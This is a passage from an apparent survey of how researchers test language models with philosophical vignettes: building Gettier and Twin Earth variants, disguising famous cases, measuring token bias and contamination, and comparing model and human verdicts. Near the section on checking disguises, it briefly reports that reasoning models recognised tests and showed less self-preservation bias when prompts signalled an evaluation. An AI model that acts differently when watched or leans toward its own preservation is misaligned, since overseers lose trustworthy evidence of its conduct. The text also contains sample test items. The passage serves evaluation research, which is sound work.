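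The shawl story uses ordinary facts in place of stipulations. Ines can't identify the fibres herself, the seller couldn't either, and she relies on the letter alone. These sentences are the same in the lucky, false-belief, sound-evidence and near-miss versions, so they can't explain why a model's verdict changes from one version to another. A researcher can also test whether the verdict differs between a shorter and a longer telling. Asking the model after its verdict what other reasons Ines had for her belief may reveal that it added details that aren't in the story.

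Other kinds of case also leave details unstated, and Grundmann and Horvath do not claim that their repair works for every kind. In a trolley story, for instance, a reader might suppose that the five people could step off the track.

### Checking the cases with people

It is better to have two different groups of people check a new case. One group answers questions about the ingredients, such as whether there is silk in the shawl, how good Ines's reasons are, and whether the laboratory tested her threads. The other group gives only the verdict, because questions about the ingredients would draw attention to the clerk's mistake. Each person should read only one version, as in the diamond experiment, because someone who reads two side by side can easily see which detail is supposed to matter.

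The researcher needs verdicts from a reasonably large group. If 90 out of 100 people say that Ines only believes, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the researcher can be confident that a large majority would agree. With 20 people, the margin would be about 13 points.

If only 60% give the expected verdict, the story may have a gap, or ordinary speakers may not share the textbook's view of cases like it. Their answers about the ingredients help a researcher decide which. If people understood that the letter was about another customer's threads and still said that Ines knows, rewriting the story until they stop saying so would only hide a real disagreement. Keeping only the stories on which people agreed also makes people look more consistent than they are, so a researcher who does this should collect new verdicts from a fresh group before comparing people with models.

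Experts can check whether details are relevant. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) added distracting details to moral vignettes and had two experts judge whether the additions were irrelevant. By the thirtieth vignette, the experts agreed almost completely that they were. But even if all 30 vignettes were faultless, up to about 10% of the rest of a large set could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level.

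### Producing cases in bulk

A good test needs dozens of stories, and writing five versions of just one by hand takes perhaps an afternoon. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, automated this work for moral dilemmas. They started with a diagram of what causes what in a dilemma and varied three features. The harm was either a means to the good outcome or a side effect, it was either avoidable or would have happened anyway, and the main character either acted or failed to stop someone else from acting. These choices give eight versions of each scenario.

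GPT-4 filled in the slots of a template, such as the person, the opportunity, the harm and the good outcome, and a program joined the pieces into stories. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will improve its facilities but close it to the public for a while. In the version where the harm is unavoidable, the city has ordered construction there anyway. The resulting set, OffTheRails, contains 50 scenarios and 400 items.

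The researchers asked GPT-4 for mild and severe versions of each scenario and wanted the harm and the good to be of similar size. Before collecting moral judgments, they had eighty participants rate how good or bad the outcomes of ten scenarios were on a seven-point scale. The severe harms scored 1.42 points lower than the mild ones, and the very good outcomes scored 0.69 points higher than the mildly good ones, so the labels were at least in the right order. The main experiment used only the mild scenarios because severe harm can mask the effects of other features.

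In that experiment, 100 people judged whether the main character's conduct was permissible and whether the character intended the harm. As the researchers had predicted, people found the conduct less permissible and were more likely to see the harm as intended when it was a means to an end or was avoidable. According to the text, acting rather than failing to act had no credible effect. In the estimates, however, actions were slightly more permissible than omissions, which is the opposite of the prediction, and the interval for this difference excludes zero.

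GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now long out of date, broadly followed the human pattern for means and for avoidable harm. Their ratings also correlated with people's, though less strongly for intention, where the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest possible rating.

The effects on people were weak, and Fränken and colleagues suggest that the stories were part of the reason. Readers might have assumed that somebody else would renovate the park if Noor did not, which would make the supposedly avoidable harm unavoidable. This is a deviant realisation, and the template would have reproduced it across many items. To turn an action into an omission, the template also added a colleague who did the renovating, so this control changed more than one feature.

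The wording would also cause problems in a concept probe. The stories open with the statement that Noor "faces a moral dilemma", and the relevant versions introduce the harm with "As a means to". A model could react to these phrases without working out what causes what.

Templates for Gettier stories could avoid this with slots for a person, a claim, good evidence, a mishap that cuts the evidence off from the facts, and an unrelated fact that makes the claim true. Using 50 sets of fillings in each of the table's five versions would give 250 items.

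Newer generators offer more variety and finer control, though they too have mostly produced moral dilemmas. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* used five vignettes for each of 200 combinations of moral theme and area of life. It favoured vignettes that an automatic scoring tool rated as the clearest examples of their themes. If the tool relies on morally loaded vocabulary, this selection favours stories whose wording reveals what is morally relevant.

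*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to make small edits to existing dilemmas. The model's instructions were to change exactly one morally irrelevant detail, such as the weather or the time of day, and no more than 10% of the text. Such edits are useful as extra controls because they shouldn't change the verdict.

### When a model writes the cases

If a model writes the new case, it may reuse details from published ones. A model trained on hundreds of Gettier stories may well produce another stopped clock or lookalike in a field, with a protagonist called Smith. The tested model was probably trained on the same stories and may recognise the pattern. As with paraphrases, the tested model should not write the cases itself.

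Using several models to write new cases reduces the influence of any one model. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) used o4-mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet to write a total of 600 moral dilemmas, to avoid bias, and selected 60. But models from different companies were probably trained on much of the same philosophy, so using several does not remove the tendencies they share.

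It is safer for the human author to ask a model for the parts of a story separately, without mentioning Gettier or knowledge. For example, the author can ask for twenty trades in which people rely on test results, then for ways a result might reach the wrong customer. The author chooses which parts to combine and writes the ending. An epistemologist can then name the published case that each story most resembles, and the author can rewrite any story that is too close to its match.

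Models may also get the structure wrong. Fränken and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both versions together, so they generated the versions separately and had people supervise that stage. Newer models probably make this mistake less often, but someone still has to check. If the writer model accidentally makes the clerk's mistake harmless, Ines has good evidence after all, and the expected verdict for the supposedly lucky version is wrong.

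### How long a new case stays new

A published variant can enter the training data of the next generation of models. Kilov and colleagues reused OffTheRails items within about two years, taking three of the twelve vignettes in their first experiment from an earlier version of the set and the other nine from published collections as well. They asked six models and a group of laypeople to identify the morally relevant features of each case, among other tasks, and other people judged which answers were better. Four models beat the laypeople at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than the laypeople on any task.

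Kilov and colleagues built new cases for a second experiment because the models might have memorised published vignettes. They chose 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351, had GPT-4o revise them, and asked an independent expert in moral philosophy to pick the best twelve. This time no model beat the laypeople at identifying relevant features, and three did significantly worse.

Contamination may explain part of this reversal, but the new cases also contained irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. A cleaner design would test old and new stories with and without the extra details. GPT-4o, which edited the cases, was one of the six tested models and was not among the three that did worse. That may be a coincidence, but the experiment can't rule out that a model benefits from having edited the cases.

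Testing a commercial model means sending the cases to the company that runs it, so even researchers who keep new cases offline should check whether the company may train on them. Keeping the cases secret also prevents other researchers from looking for gaps in the stories. A compromise is to publish half of a set along with the template and keep the other half private. If the halves were equally difficult to begin with and later models do better on the published half, those models were probably trained on the published stories.

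A model could score equally well on the two halves even if the private stories were no longer a fair test. In the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training a model on rewritten problems from one half of a benchmark raised its scores on both halves by about the same amount. A model trained on published stories about Ines and the laboratory might similarly learn to answer that the character doesn't know whenever somebody sends the wrong customer's result. A story that fills the same template with a jeweller and a gemstone report would then be a poor test of the concept, so the author would need a new kind of mishap as well as new details.

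## How is a famous case disguised, and how does one know that the disguise holds?

A tester disguises a famous case by changing everything except its structure and expected verdict, then gives a model both versions and compares the answers. If the model does well on the original and badly on the disguised version, the familiar surface was probably helping it. That inference only works if the disguised version is no harder than the original and nothing relevant to the verdict has changed.

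### What has to go

The easiest cues to remove are names, both those of the characters, such as Smith, Jones and Gödel, and that of the problem. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) compares a prompt that begins "You know the Trolley Problem" with one that only describes the situation, because naming the problem might trigger a default answer from training. The second prompt still has a runaway trolley, a lever and five people tied to the tracks, so a model could easily recognise it. A disguise also has to remove stock details like these, along with barns, façades and XYZ.

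The order in which a story is told can also reveal the famous case behind it. Gettier stories usually present the evidence, then the belief, then the accident that makes the belief true. A disguised version can start with the accident, but readers may then judge the belief differently, so the tester should try the new order on people before using it to test a model.

Philosophers' writing is also recognisable by phrases such as "suppose that" and "unbeknownst to him". One can avoid them by presenting the same facts in a letter or an insurance claim.

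The closing question also marks the genre. "Does she know?" may prompt a model to deny that she knows, much as "How is this possible?" prompted models to look for tricks in the riddles that Fascendini and colleagues altered. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) varies the form of the question itself, for example by replacing "Is it true that" with "Does it follow that". In a disguised case, the question can be about something a character said or has to do.

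### Twin Earth in a kitchen

The following story disguises Putnam's question about whether the liquid on the distant planet is water.

> Twelve old pans hang in Tom's kitchen. They are reddish, they heat quickly, and two that he left outside have turned green. Tom has used copper pans for forty years, and he told his neighbour that these were copper too. He bought them from a diver who had found them in a wreck. The people who made them had never traded with anyone else. They dug the metal from their own hills and used it for pans and roofs. Last month a museum tested one of the twelve and found that it is a mixture of three elements. Tom's other pans, like those in kitchens everywhere else, are made of a single element, which is not one of the three.

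The question is whether Tom was right when he told his neighbour that the pans were copper. On Putnam's account he was wrong, because "copper" applies only to the same metal as the samples that people around him call copper. For each line of the original, the table lists a change that might look harmless but would affect the verdict.

| Twin Earth | Kitchen version | A change that would spoil it |
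|---|---|---|
| A distant planet almost exactly like ours | A people who never traded with anyone else | Centuries of trade, with everyone using the word for both metals |
| A liquid that fills lakes and quenches thirst | A reddish metal for pans and roofs | A material named for its use, such as glue |
| H2O here and XYZ there | One element here and a mixture of three others there | The same element with different impurities |
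| Speakers in 1750, before anyone could tell the liquids apart | Tom speaks before the museum's test | Tom knows the result and is using the word loosely |
| The seas "contain XYZ and not water" | The pan "is a mixture of three elements" | The pan "is imitation copper" |
| What does "water" refer to? | Was Tom right that the pans were copper? | Would the pans do as copper pans? |

Trade matters because it can lead people to use one word for two materials. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so a story about jade ornaments could have the opposite verdict to the famous case. Glue would also fail, because anything that sticks things together in the right way is glue, whatever its chemistry.

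The kitchen setting also causes a problem for the companion case, in which there is no second planet and our own liquid turns out to have been XYZ all along. To match that case, the museum would have to find that the metal from every known copper mine is the mixture, and Tom's pans would then be copper. If it found only that all of Tom's pans are the mixture, they would not be copper, because cooks elsewhere would still be using the single element.

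The disguised story leaves out one part of Putnam's argument, that two speakers can have the same thoughts and still refer to different things. To test that, the story would need a character from the wreck's home country who has a word for the metal. Any disguise must also keep one cue, a lookalike with a different composition, because that is what makes the case a Twin Earth case. The story weakens this cue by describing the pans only as resembling copper in ordinary use.

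Changing a single letter can change people's verdict on a case. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people considered it unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats, while the models considered both unethical. A tester who replaced the cats with rats to disguise the story would have changed the case for human readers. If the model then gave the same verdict, it would be wrong by human standards, but a tester who thought the swap was harmless would mistake this for robustness.

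### Token bias

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) gave the method of comparing matched problems its current form. Binz and Schulz had already reported in 2023 that small changes to psychological vignettes could make GPT-3 answer wrongly. Jiang and colleagues added a statistical test and a definition of token bias. A model has token bias if changing some of a problem's words, while keeping its logic, shifts the model's answers in a predictable direction.

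Their test looks only at pairs in which the model solves one version and fails the other. Let n₁₂ be the number of pairs in which it solves only the original, and n₂₁ the number in which it solves only the changed version. If the wording makes no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. The test statistic is

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂).

Suppose a model solves both versions in 60 of 100 pairs, neither in 15, only the original in 20 and only the disguised version in 5. Then z = −15/5 = −3, and a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. The same test works for concept probes if "solves" means "gives the expected verdict".

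The best-known result comes from Jiang and colleagues, who showed each model the Linda problem as a worked example and then asked it a new question of the same type. When they rewrote the example around someone called Bob and left the new questions unchanged, every model did worse on those questions. This shows that the name "Linda" helped the models, but not that they had memorised the answer to a particular case.

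Another of their experiments is closer to a disguise. In a well-known puzzle, someone has to find the fastest three of 25 horses by racing at most five at a time, without a stopwatch. GPT-4 and Claude solved it less reliably when the puzzle used other animals, such as bunnies, instead of horses.

A famous name can also make models perform worse. Models did better on problems about celebrities when Jiang and colleagues replaced Taylor Swift with an unknown Lauren, presumably because what they had learned about the singer distracted them from the logic. These models all date from 2024 or earlier.

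Later work suggests that changing names doesn't matter much in problems that are not famous. *DERELAB* (2026) gave seven models reasoning problems with the same structure, using either real things or invented words such as "viatud". The names had no reliable overall effect on accuracy, though all seven models did better with real things in one type of task. A name like "Gödel" may need disguising because it is associated with a published answer, whereas nobody had published answers to these problems.

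### Paradoxes in masks

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) ran the most direct recent test of disguise, in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* They tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 16 configurations. They asked every question four times. Average accuracy was 96% on 50 standard probability exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems, which they had written themselves or adapted and reworded so that models would not recognise them.

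They also compared some classical paradoxes in their usual wording with masked versions. In one, passengers board a full plane. The first takes a random seat, and each later passenger sits in their own seat unless it is taken. The last passenger has a 1/2 chance of getting the right seat. In the masked version, printed with the other problems in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (2026), the passengers are dogs and the seats are kennels. An untrained dog goes first, 46 trained dogs follow, and the answer is still 1/2.

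The models solved the classical versions almost perfectly, except for Simpson's paradox. On the masked versions, accuracy fell by over 20% on average. Avena and colleagues do not say whether this is a fall in percentage points or a relative fall, but if accuracy starts close to 100%, both readings put it below 80% on the masked versions.

The small number of problems is a bigger concern. The text doesn't include a count of the pairs. If the masked versions all come from the set of 20, there are at most 19, since the researchers excluded a problem about two envelopes because their changes had made it harder. Asking each question four times makes the score on each problem more precise but doesn't make up for having so few problems. Scores fell most without step-by-step reasoning, which suggests that some models could have solved the masked problems but answered too quickly.

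One of the masked problems was not really a disguise. In the classical Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat or a sheep, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In the new version, one of the two sheep is worth a fortune to its owner, and the contestant wants this "golden" sheep instead of the car. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He randomly opens one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

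The contestant should now stay. If the first choice was the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it was the ordinary sheep, he could only have revealed the golden one, so this possibility is gone. If it was the car, he would have revealed the ordinary sheep half the time. The chance that the golden sheep is behind the chosen door is therefore

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

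Several models answered "switch", which is good evidence that they were reciting, but the problem was a flipped variant. The researchers do not mention leaving this problem out of the average. If they included it, the fall of over 20% partly measures something other than the effect of disguise.

Another item shows how easily a disguise can change the mathematics. A thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees one of them, which is a petunia. The chance that both are petunias is 1/2. If Bob had learned only that at least one was a petunia, the chance would be 1/3. A writer who treated the two versions as equivalent would mark correct answers wrong.

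### A trolley in the sky

In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models three versions of the trolley problem, one of them disguised, and collected 750 responses from each model. One version asks whether it is permissible to turn the trolley, and another asks what the model would do. In the disguised version, an air traffic controller has given a light aircraft permission for an emergency landing when a plane carrying five people also asks to land on the only runway. The controller can do nothing, or revoke the permission and let the light aircraft crash.

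The last two versions are the ones to compare because both ask for a decision. Four models chose to save the five every time in both versions. GPT-4o did so in 100% of its answers about the trolley but only 75% about the aircraft, and the largest Qwen 2.5 model fell from 100% to 46%. Aya-23 rose from 30% to 100%.

Schelb and colleagues describe the aircraft version as equivalent, but it differs in at least two ways that could matter morally. First, the controller has to take back a permission, which may feel like breaking a promise. Second, the pilot was already in danger and needed the runway to survive, while the workman on the side track was safe until somebody turned the trolley towards him. So the controller is choosing whom to rescue, which many people find easier to justify than killing one person to save five.

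GPT-4o may therefore have had a reason to answer differently, so the drop is not evidence that it was reciting in the trolley version. A closer disguise would leave out the earlier permission and put the one person somewhere safe. The version about permissibility is also hard to compare with the version that asks for a decision, because they differ in more than the question. Only the permissibility version mentions "Mrs. Foot", named after Philippa Foot, the philosopher who introduced the problem.

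### Checking the disguise

A tester can use a proof to confirm the answer to a masked probability problem, but has to rely on people's judgments for a concept probe. One group can read the original case and another the disguised version. If 85% say that the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water but only 60% say that Tom's pans aren't copper, the disguise has probably changed something that matters. If each group has 200 people and about 85% of each give the expected verdict, a difference of up to seven points could be due to chance.

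Matching percentages are not enough, since people may reach the same verdict for different reasons. A few philosophers could read the disguised story without being told its source and list the features the verdict depends on. If any of them mentions the museum's authority or the price of the pans, the story needs rewriting.

Researchers do not always ask for outside checks. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses 100 scenarios written by the experimenter, many of them based on canonical cases, and no independent panel of ethicists validated them. The study doesn't need a correct answer for each scenario because it only compares models' verdicts with one another, but a disguised case needs one because the test depends on its having the same verdict as the original.

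The tester also needs to check whether the model recognises the case despite the disguise. As with an undisguised case, the tester can ask about the source in a separate session and use unrelated stories as a control. A correct answer shows only that the model can recognise the case when asked for its source. It may not have done so when it gave its verdict.

The reasoning that a model writes before its verdict is better evidence of what happened at the time. Avena and colleagues found that some of the stronger models explicitly named the original version of a disguised problem. A model may also recognise a test without naming the source. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with extended reasoning sometimes recognised that a dilemma was a test, and that reasoning models showed much less self-preservation bias when the prompt contained signs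 of an evaluation. Reasoning that mentions neither the source nor a test is weaker evidence that the disguise held, since a model need not write down everything that influenced its answer.

The tester can then compare the stories the model recognised with those it did not. Suppose the model recognises 16 of 40 disguised stories, and gives the expected verdict on 15 of those 16 but on only 15 of the other 24. It may have taken some of its verdicts from the famous cases it recognised. But the recognised stories may also have been clearer, and so easier for any reader to judge.

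### When the model sees through it

If a model writes that Tom's pans are a version of Twin Earth, the disguise has failed, but it is unclear what one can conclude about the model. A philosopher would probably notice the resemblance too. To see what a kitchen and a planet have in common, a reader has to ignore almost everything in both stories except the features that matter, which is a large part of understanding the case. But the model may only have recalled "it isn't water" and replaced "water" with "copper".

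*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) uses "memorization" to mean nearly exact retrieval, which usually survives only small changes of wording. It uses "comprehension" for behaviour that survives a change of form but still comes from learned patterns of words, and treats reasoning as something further. The kitchen story shares hardly any wording with Putnam's, so a model that gets it right is probably not memorising in this narrow sense, but its answer alone doesn't show whether it relied on comprehension or reasoning.

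Better models will presumably recognize more disguised cases. If the gap between originals and masked versions shrinks from one generation of models to the next, the newer models may be better at judging cases, or only better at recognizing them. The Florence problems may also become easier to recognize because the mathematicians have published them with solutions. In one masked problem, a couple on holiday keep visiting the sea until they have had more calm days than rough ones. The published solution is still written in terms of a family having boys and girls, as in the original puzzle, so a model trained on the paper could learn the connection directly.

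A model can recognise a case without reciting its verdict. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) combines two tests for memorised answers, one using paraphrases that preserve the meaning and the other using small edits that change it. A model that recognises disguised cases can pass the paraphrase test whether it recites the verdict or reasons its way to it, so the tester has to rely on the edit.

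In the kitchen story, the museum could find that the pans from the wreck are made of the same single element as Tom's other pans, in which case Tom was right that they are copper. If a model's answer mentions Twin Earth but agrees with Tom, the model has distinguished the two cases. If the answer mentions Twin Earth and still denies that the pans are copper, the model has repeated Putnam's verdict where it doesn't apply.

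## What have experiments with philosophical vignettes found?

When models judge published vignettes, their average answers often come close to people's. The agreement varies by concept, and it weakened sharply when researchers changed a few words in published items. Few of the experiments controlled for contamination. The experiments deal with intention, consent, cause, household objects, moral permissibility and free will, so they give only indirect evidence about the coin story, the fake barns, Twin Earth and the Gödel story.

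### The chairman and the motion detector

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read a version in which the programme helps the environment, and only 23% of them said he helped it intentionally. The chairman is equally indifferent in both versions, so the badness of a side effect seems to influence whether people call it intentional.

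Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave this story and the materials of seven other studies to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. They ran each study 100 or 200 times per model. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini always answered that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and never that he helped it intentionally. Llama 2's answers to the two versions differed in the same direction but varied more. In seven of the eight studies, the models' answers varied less on average than people's.

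Uniform answers are weak evidence that a model is reciting its training data. Reciting would produce them, but running one model 100 times is more like asking one person the same question 100 times than like asking 100 people, and a person with a settled view would also give the same answer each time.

Contamination is a bigger worry. Knobe's chairman story had been in print for twenty years, both in the version where the programme does harm and in the one where it helps. A model that responds differently to the two versions could be repeating published results.

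Almeida and colleagues concede that models may have memorised the answers to their older, much-cited items, but point out that two newer studies produced the same close match. One, still a manuscript at the time, was about deception. In one of its vignettes, a dying woman asks a doctor whether her son is well, and the doctor knows that the son has just died in an accident. The vignette has three versions, written to make deception seem forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Across nine such versions, GPT-4's average judgments correlated with people's at 0.96, and Gemini's at 0.82.

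The other newer study, from 2023, was about hindsight. People who learn that an accident happened tend to judge that it was more likely all along, and that whoever took the risk was more negligent. Most of the models showed this tendency much more strongly than people did. Almeida and colleagues conclude that models can match people closely on items not in their training data.

Their evidence makes this plausible but does not establish it. A preprint of the deception manuscript may have been online before the models' training ended. All four models came out in 2023, Claude 2.1 only in November and Gemini Pro only in December, so they may have been trained on the hindsight paper as well. Ethicists have also long debated whether doctors may lie to dying patients, and a model could learn the usual verdicts from those debates without having seen the new vignettes.

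Other evidence also suggests that models do well on unseen studies. GPT-4 has reportedly predicted the effects of social-science experiments published after its training about as well as those of earlier ones. If so, it can't have remembered the newer results. But predicting a group's average response is a different task from deciding whether a concept applies, and a new experiment may test a familiar idea.

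One of the older studies suggests that exposure to a study is not enough to make a model agree with people. A 2017 study of causation produced some of the lowest correlations of all between models' answers and people's, and only GPT-4's correlation was significant, at 0.68.

In one of the causation stories, Suzy and Billy both arrive in a room at nine o'clock, although their boss has told Billy to stay away. A motion detector goes off because two people are in the room. People agree more strongly that Billy caused this when he was told to stay away than when he was allowed to come. In another version, one person is enough to set off the detector, and the effect reverses: people see Billy as less of a cause when he disobeys.

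All four models rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause in stories where both people were needed. In stories where one was enough, Claude's and Llama 2's ratings shifted in the same direction as people's, but GPT-4 and Gemini still rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause. GPT-4's increase was smaller than in the first kind of story, so its ratings did depend on how the detector worked. It may have learned that people blame rule-breakers, but not when they stop doing so.

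A 2022 study of consent resembles a divergence case. According to its researchers, most academics who write about consent in philosophy, law or medical ethics hold that consent is valid only if the decision is autonomous. The researchers compared people who think a decision through with people who could do so but don't bother. Laypeople rated the consent of those who didn't bother as slightly more valid (6.38 on average, against 5.98). The models rated it as less valid, which is closer to the academic view.

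The models may have learned the academics' concept of consent from academic writing, but this explanation only partly fits GPT-4, which gave ratings well above the middle of the scale even when the person was incapable of careful reflection. Almeida and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have given too much weight to the person's explicit agreement.

### Agreement story by story

Two sets of judgments can correlate highly and still differ on many individual cases. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 206 stories from 24 published papers, 144 about causes and 62 about whether an action was morally permissible. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story. The researchers classed a story as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said yes, and otherwise used the majority's answer.

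GPT-4 agreed with people more often than any other model did, but only on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral ones. Since people were split on 29 of the 62 moral stories, a program that called every moral story ambiguous would have scored 47%. The models may have had trouble recognising which stories divide people. On the stories where people had a clear majority view, GPT-4 did better than chance, and better on the moral stories than on the causal ones.

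Nie and colleagues also had experts mark which features each story contained, such as whether someone broke a rule or whether the harm was avoidable. They could then compare how much each feature changed people's answers and models' answers. People were less willing to permit an action that used personal force, such as pushing someone. Only GPT-4 and ChatGPT shared this tendency. People were also more willing to accept a harm that was a side effect than one that was a means to the good outcome, but no model showed a clear preference of this kind. (In the newly generated dilemmas of Fränken and colleagues, GPT-4 did broadly follow people on this point.)

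In a small follow-up, the researchers checked whether the models had misread the stories. They asked four models to explain 20 answers each that disagreed with people's. An older, smaller model got facts of the story wrong in 11 of its 20 explanations, and GPT-4 did so in none. So GPT-4's disagreements with people probably came from how it weighed the facts.

All of these stories came from published papers, and the main analysis does not separate stories that were in a model's training data from those that were not. Still, the low agreement makes it unlikely that the models were largely repeating the published results. Many of the stories may have been in the training data as part of appendices, which often list the items without people's answers.

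### Is it still a mop?

Some vignettes test where the boundary of a category lies. Musker and Pavlick (2023), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, mention one about a raccoon surgically altered to look and behave like a skunk. People say that it is still a raccoon. Their own experiment used stories about mops, pencils and whistles, which psychologists had written in 2004 to test a theory of how people think about artefacts.

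In the mop story, Jane needs to wipe up a spill, so she makes an object out of thick cloth and a four-foot stick. Later John finds it, thinks it would be good for wiping up a spill and presses the cloth against the water. There are four altered versions, and each changes one thing:

- the object's history, so that it came together by accident while Jane was cleaning the attic
- its structure, so that it has plastic bags instead of cloth
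- John's goal, so that he picks it up absent-mindedly while looking for food
- John's action, so that he presses the bare end of the stick against the water

For each version, the questions included whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop.

According to the theory, structure and action affect people's judgments directly, while history and goal work mainly through them. For example, if John has an object with absorbent cloth on the end of a stick, the fact that nobody designed it should have little effect on people's judgments. People's answers in 2004 mostly fit this prediction. On the question about the object's name, structure affected answers far more than any other factor.

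GPT-4's answers followed a pattern very similar to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.92 on the rating scale that people had used. GPT-3's correlation was 0.67 on that scale and 0.81 when it answered yes or no instead. When asked what to call the object, GPT-3 also gave too much weight to how someone used it.

Each altered version changes a single feature, so they are good controls for the concept. But the psychologists had published all of them, along with people's answers, nearly twenty years earlier, which makes them poor controls for contamination. GPT-3's training data could have included the same paper, yet it did worse, so exposure alone does not explain GPT-4's result. However, a more capable model may also memorize more of its training data.

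In the whistle story, a character wants to call his dog using a shell with a broken tip. In the version with the wrong action, he whispers the dog's name into the shell instead of blowing. GPT-3 answered that the dog would probably come, which was reasonable but not the intended answer. When Musker and Pavlick changed the name to a random word, GPT-3 answered that the dog would not come. This provided a small control, because the edit was their own and GPT-3 could not have taken its new answer from the 2004 paper.

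Musker and Pavlick are cautious about GPT-4's success. Psychologists generally assume that answering such questions requires a representation grounded in the physical world. If a model trained mostly on text can answer them as people do, the test may never have measured such grounding in either models or people.

### A word or two changed

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* most directly tests whether models' agreement with people depends on published wording. It builds on a finding that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 published moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95. The researchers took 30 of these scenarios, each a single sentence, and altered their meaning by changing a few words, or sometimes only one letter. About half of 374 participants rated the originals and the rest rated the edited sentences, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

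Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Centaur, rated both sets. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original sentences, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones.

The models changed their ratings less than people did. People's average rating of a sentence moved by 2.20 points between the two wordings, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25. The table gives examples, with the average rating before and after each edit.

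| Sentence | Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone takes a shortcut on a marathon course in order to win | "took a shortcut" becomes "ran" | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Someone cuts off an elder's beard to shame him | "shame" becomes "shave" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Someone campaigns to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | "wrongfully" becomes "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
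| Someone closes a lift door on an elderly neighbour | "neighbor" becomes "mosquito" | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Someone copies a classmate's exam answers | the answers become notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

In the first example, the edited sentence describes someone who runs in a marathon to win. GPT-4o-mini rated this as almost maximally unethical, slightly worse than cheating. The model did respond to at least one other edit, since its rating of copying from a classmate changed more than people's did.

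The models also probably didn't treat the changes as misprints. Models and people received the same instructions, which warned that some words would be surprising but were not errors. The results resemble the medical cases in which models advised doctors to override parents who had already consented, but these results can be compared with human ratings.

However, the human ratings are not a perfect standard. When the researchers changed helping a man in a wheelchair "cross" a busy intersection to helping him "into" one, people's average rating fell only from 3.32 to 1.76. Some participants presumably missed the edit or assumed he wanted to go there. Several edited sentences, such as the one about the mosquito, are also so odd that it is hard to say how they should be rated.

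The evidence is also weaker for two of the models, Llama and Centaur. People's ratings of the original and edited sentences correlated at 0.54. The correlations for GPT-4o-mini (0.99) and GPT-3.5 (0.89) were clearly higher, but those for Llama (0.80) and Centaur (0.83) did not differ significantly from people's after a correction for multiple tests. A different analysis did find that the edits affected these models and people differently.

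All 30 originals came from studies published between 2015 and 2022, so they may well be in the models' training data. The researchers think the models respond to similar wording rather than similar meaning, which would produce these results whether or not the models had memorised any particular sentence. A model might rate any sentence with "marathon" and "in order to win" as cheating because most such sentences in its training data were about cheats.

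The researchers could help separate these explanations by writing a second set of pairs from scratch, with edits of the same size. If models reacted to the new edits as strongly as people did, their failures on the published sentences would suggest memorisation. If they missed the new edits too, the cause would be more general. None of the four models is recent, so newer ones might do better on both sets.

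### One dilemma, four prompts

A model's verdict on the same case can also change when only the question changes. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* re-examined a 2025 finding that one of OpenAI's reasoning models gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to the trolley and footbridge dilemmas, where a utilitarian answer favours sacrificing one person to save five.

The original prompt named the dilemma without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" The new experiment tried three other versions. One asked for "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", one described the situation instead of naming it, and one asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Each model answered each version 100 times. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers, meaning pull the lever or push the man.

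| Prompt | GPT-4o, trolley | GPT-4o, footbridge | GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | o3-mini, footbridge | o3, footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
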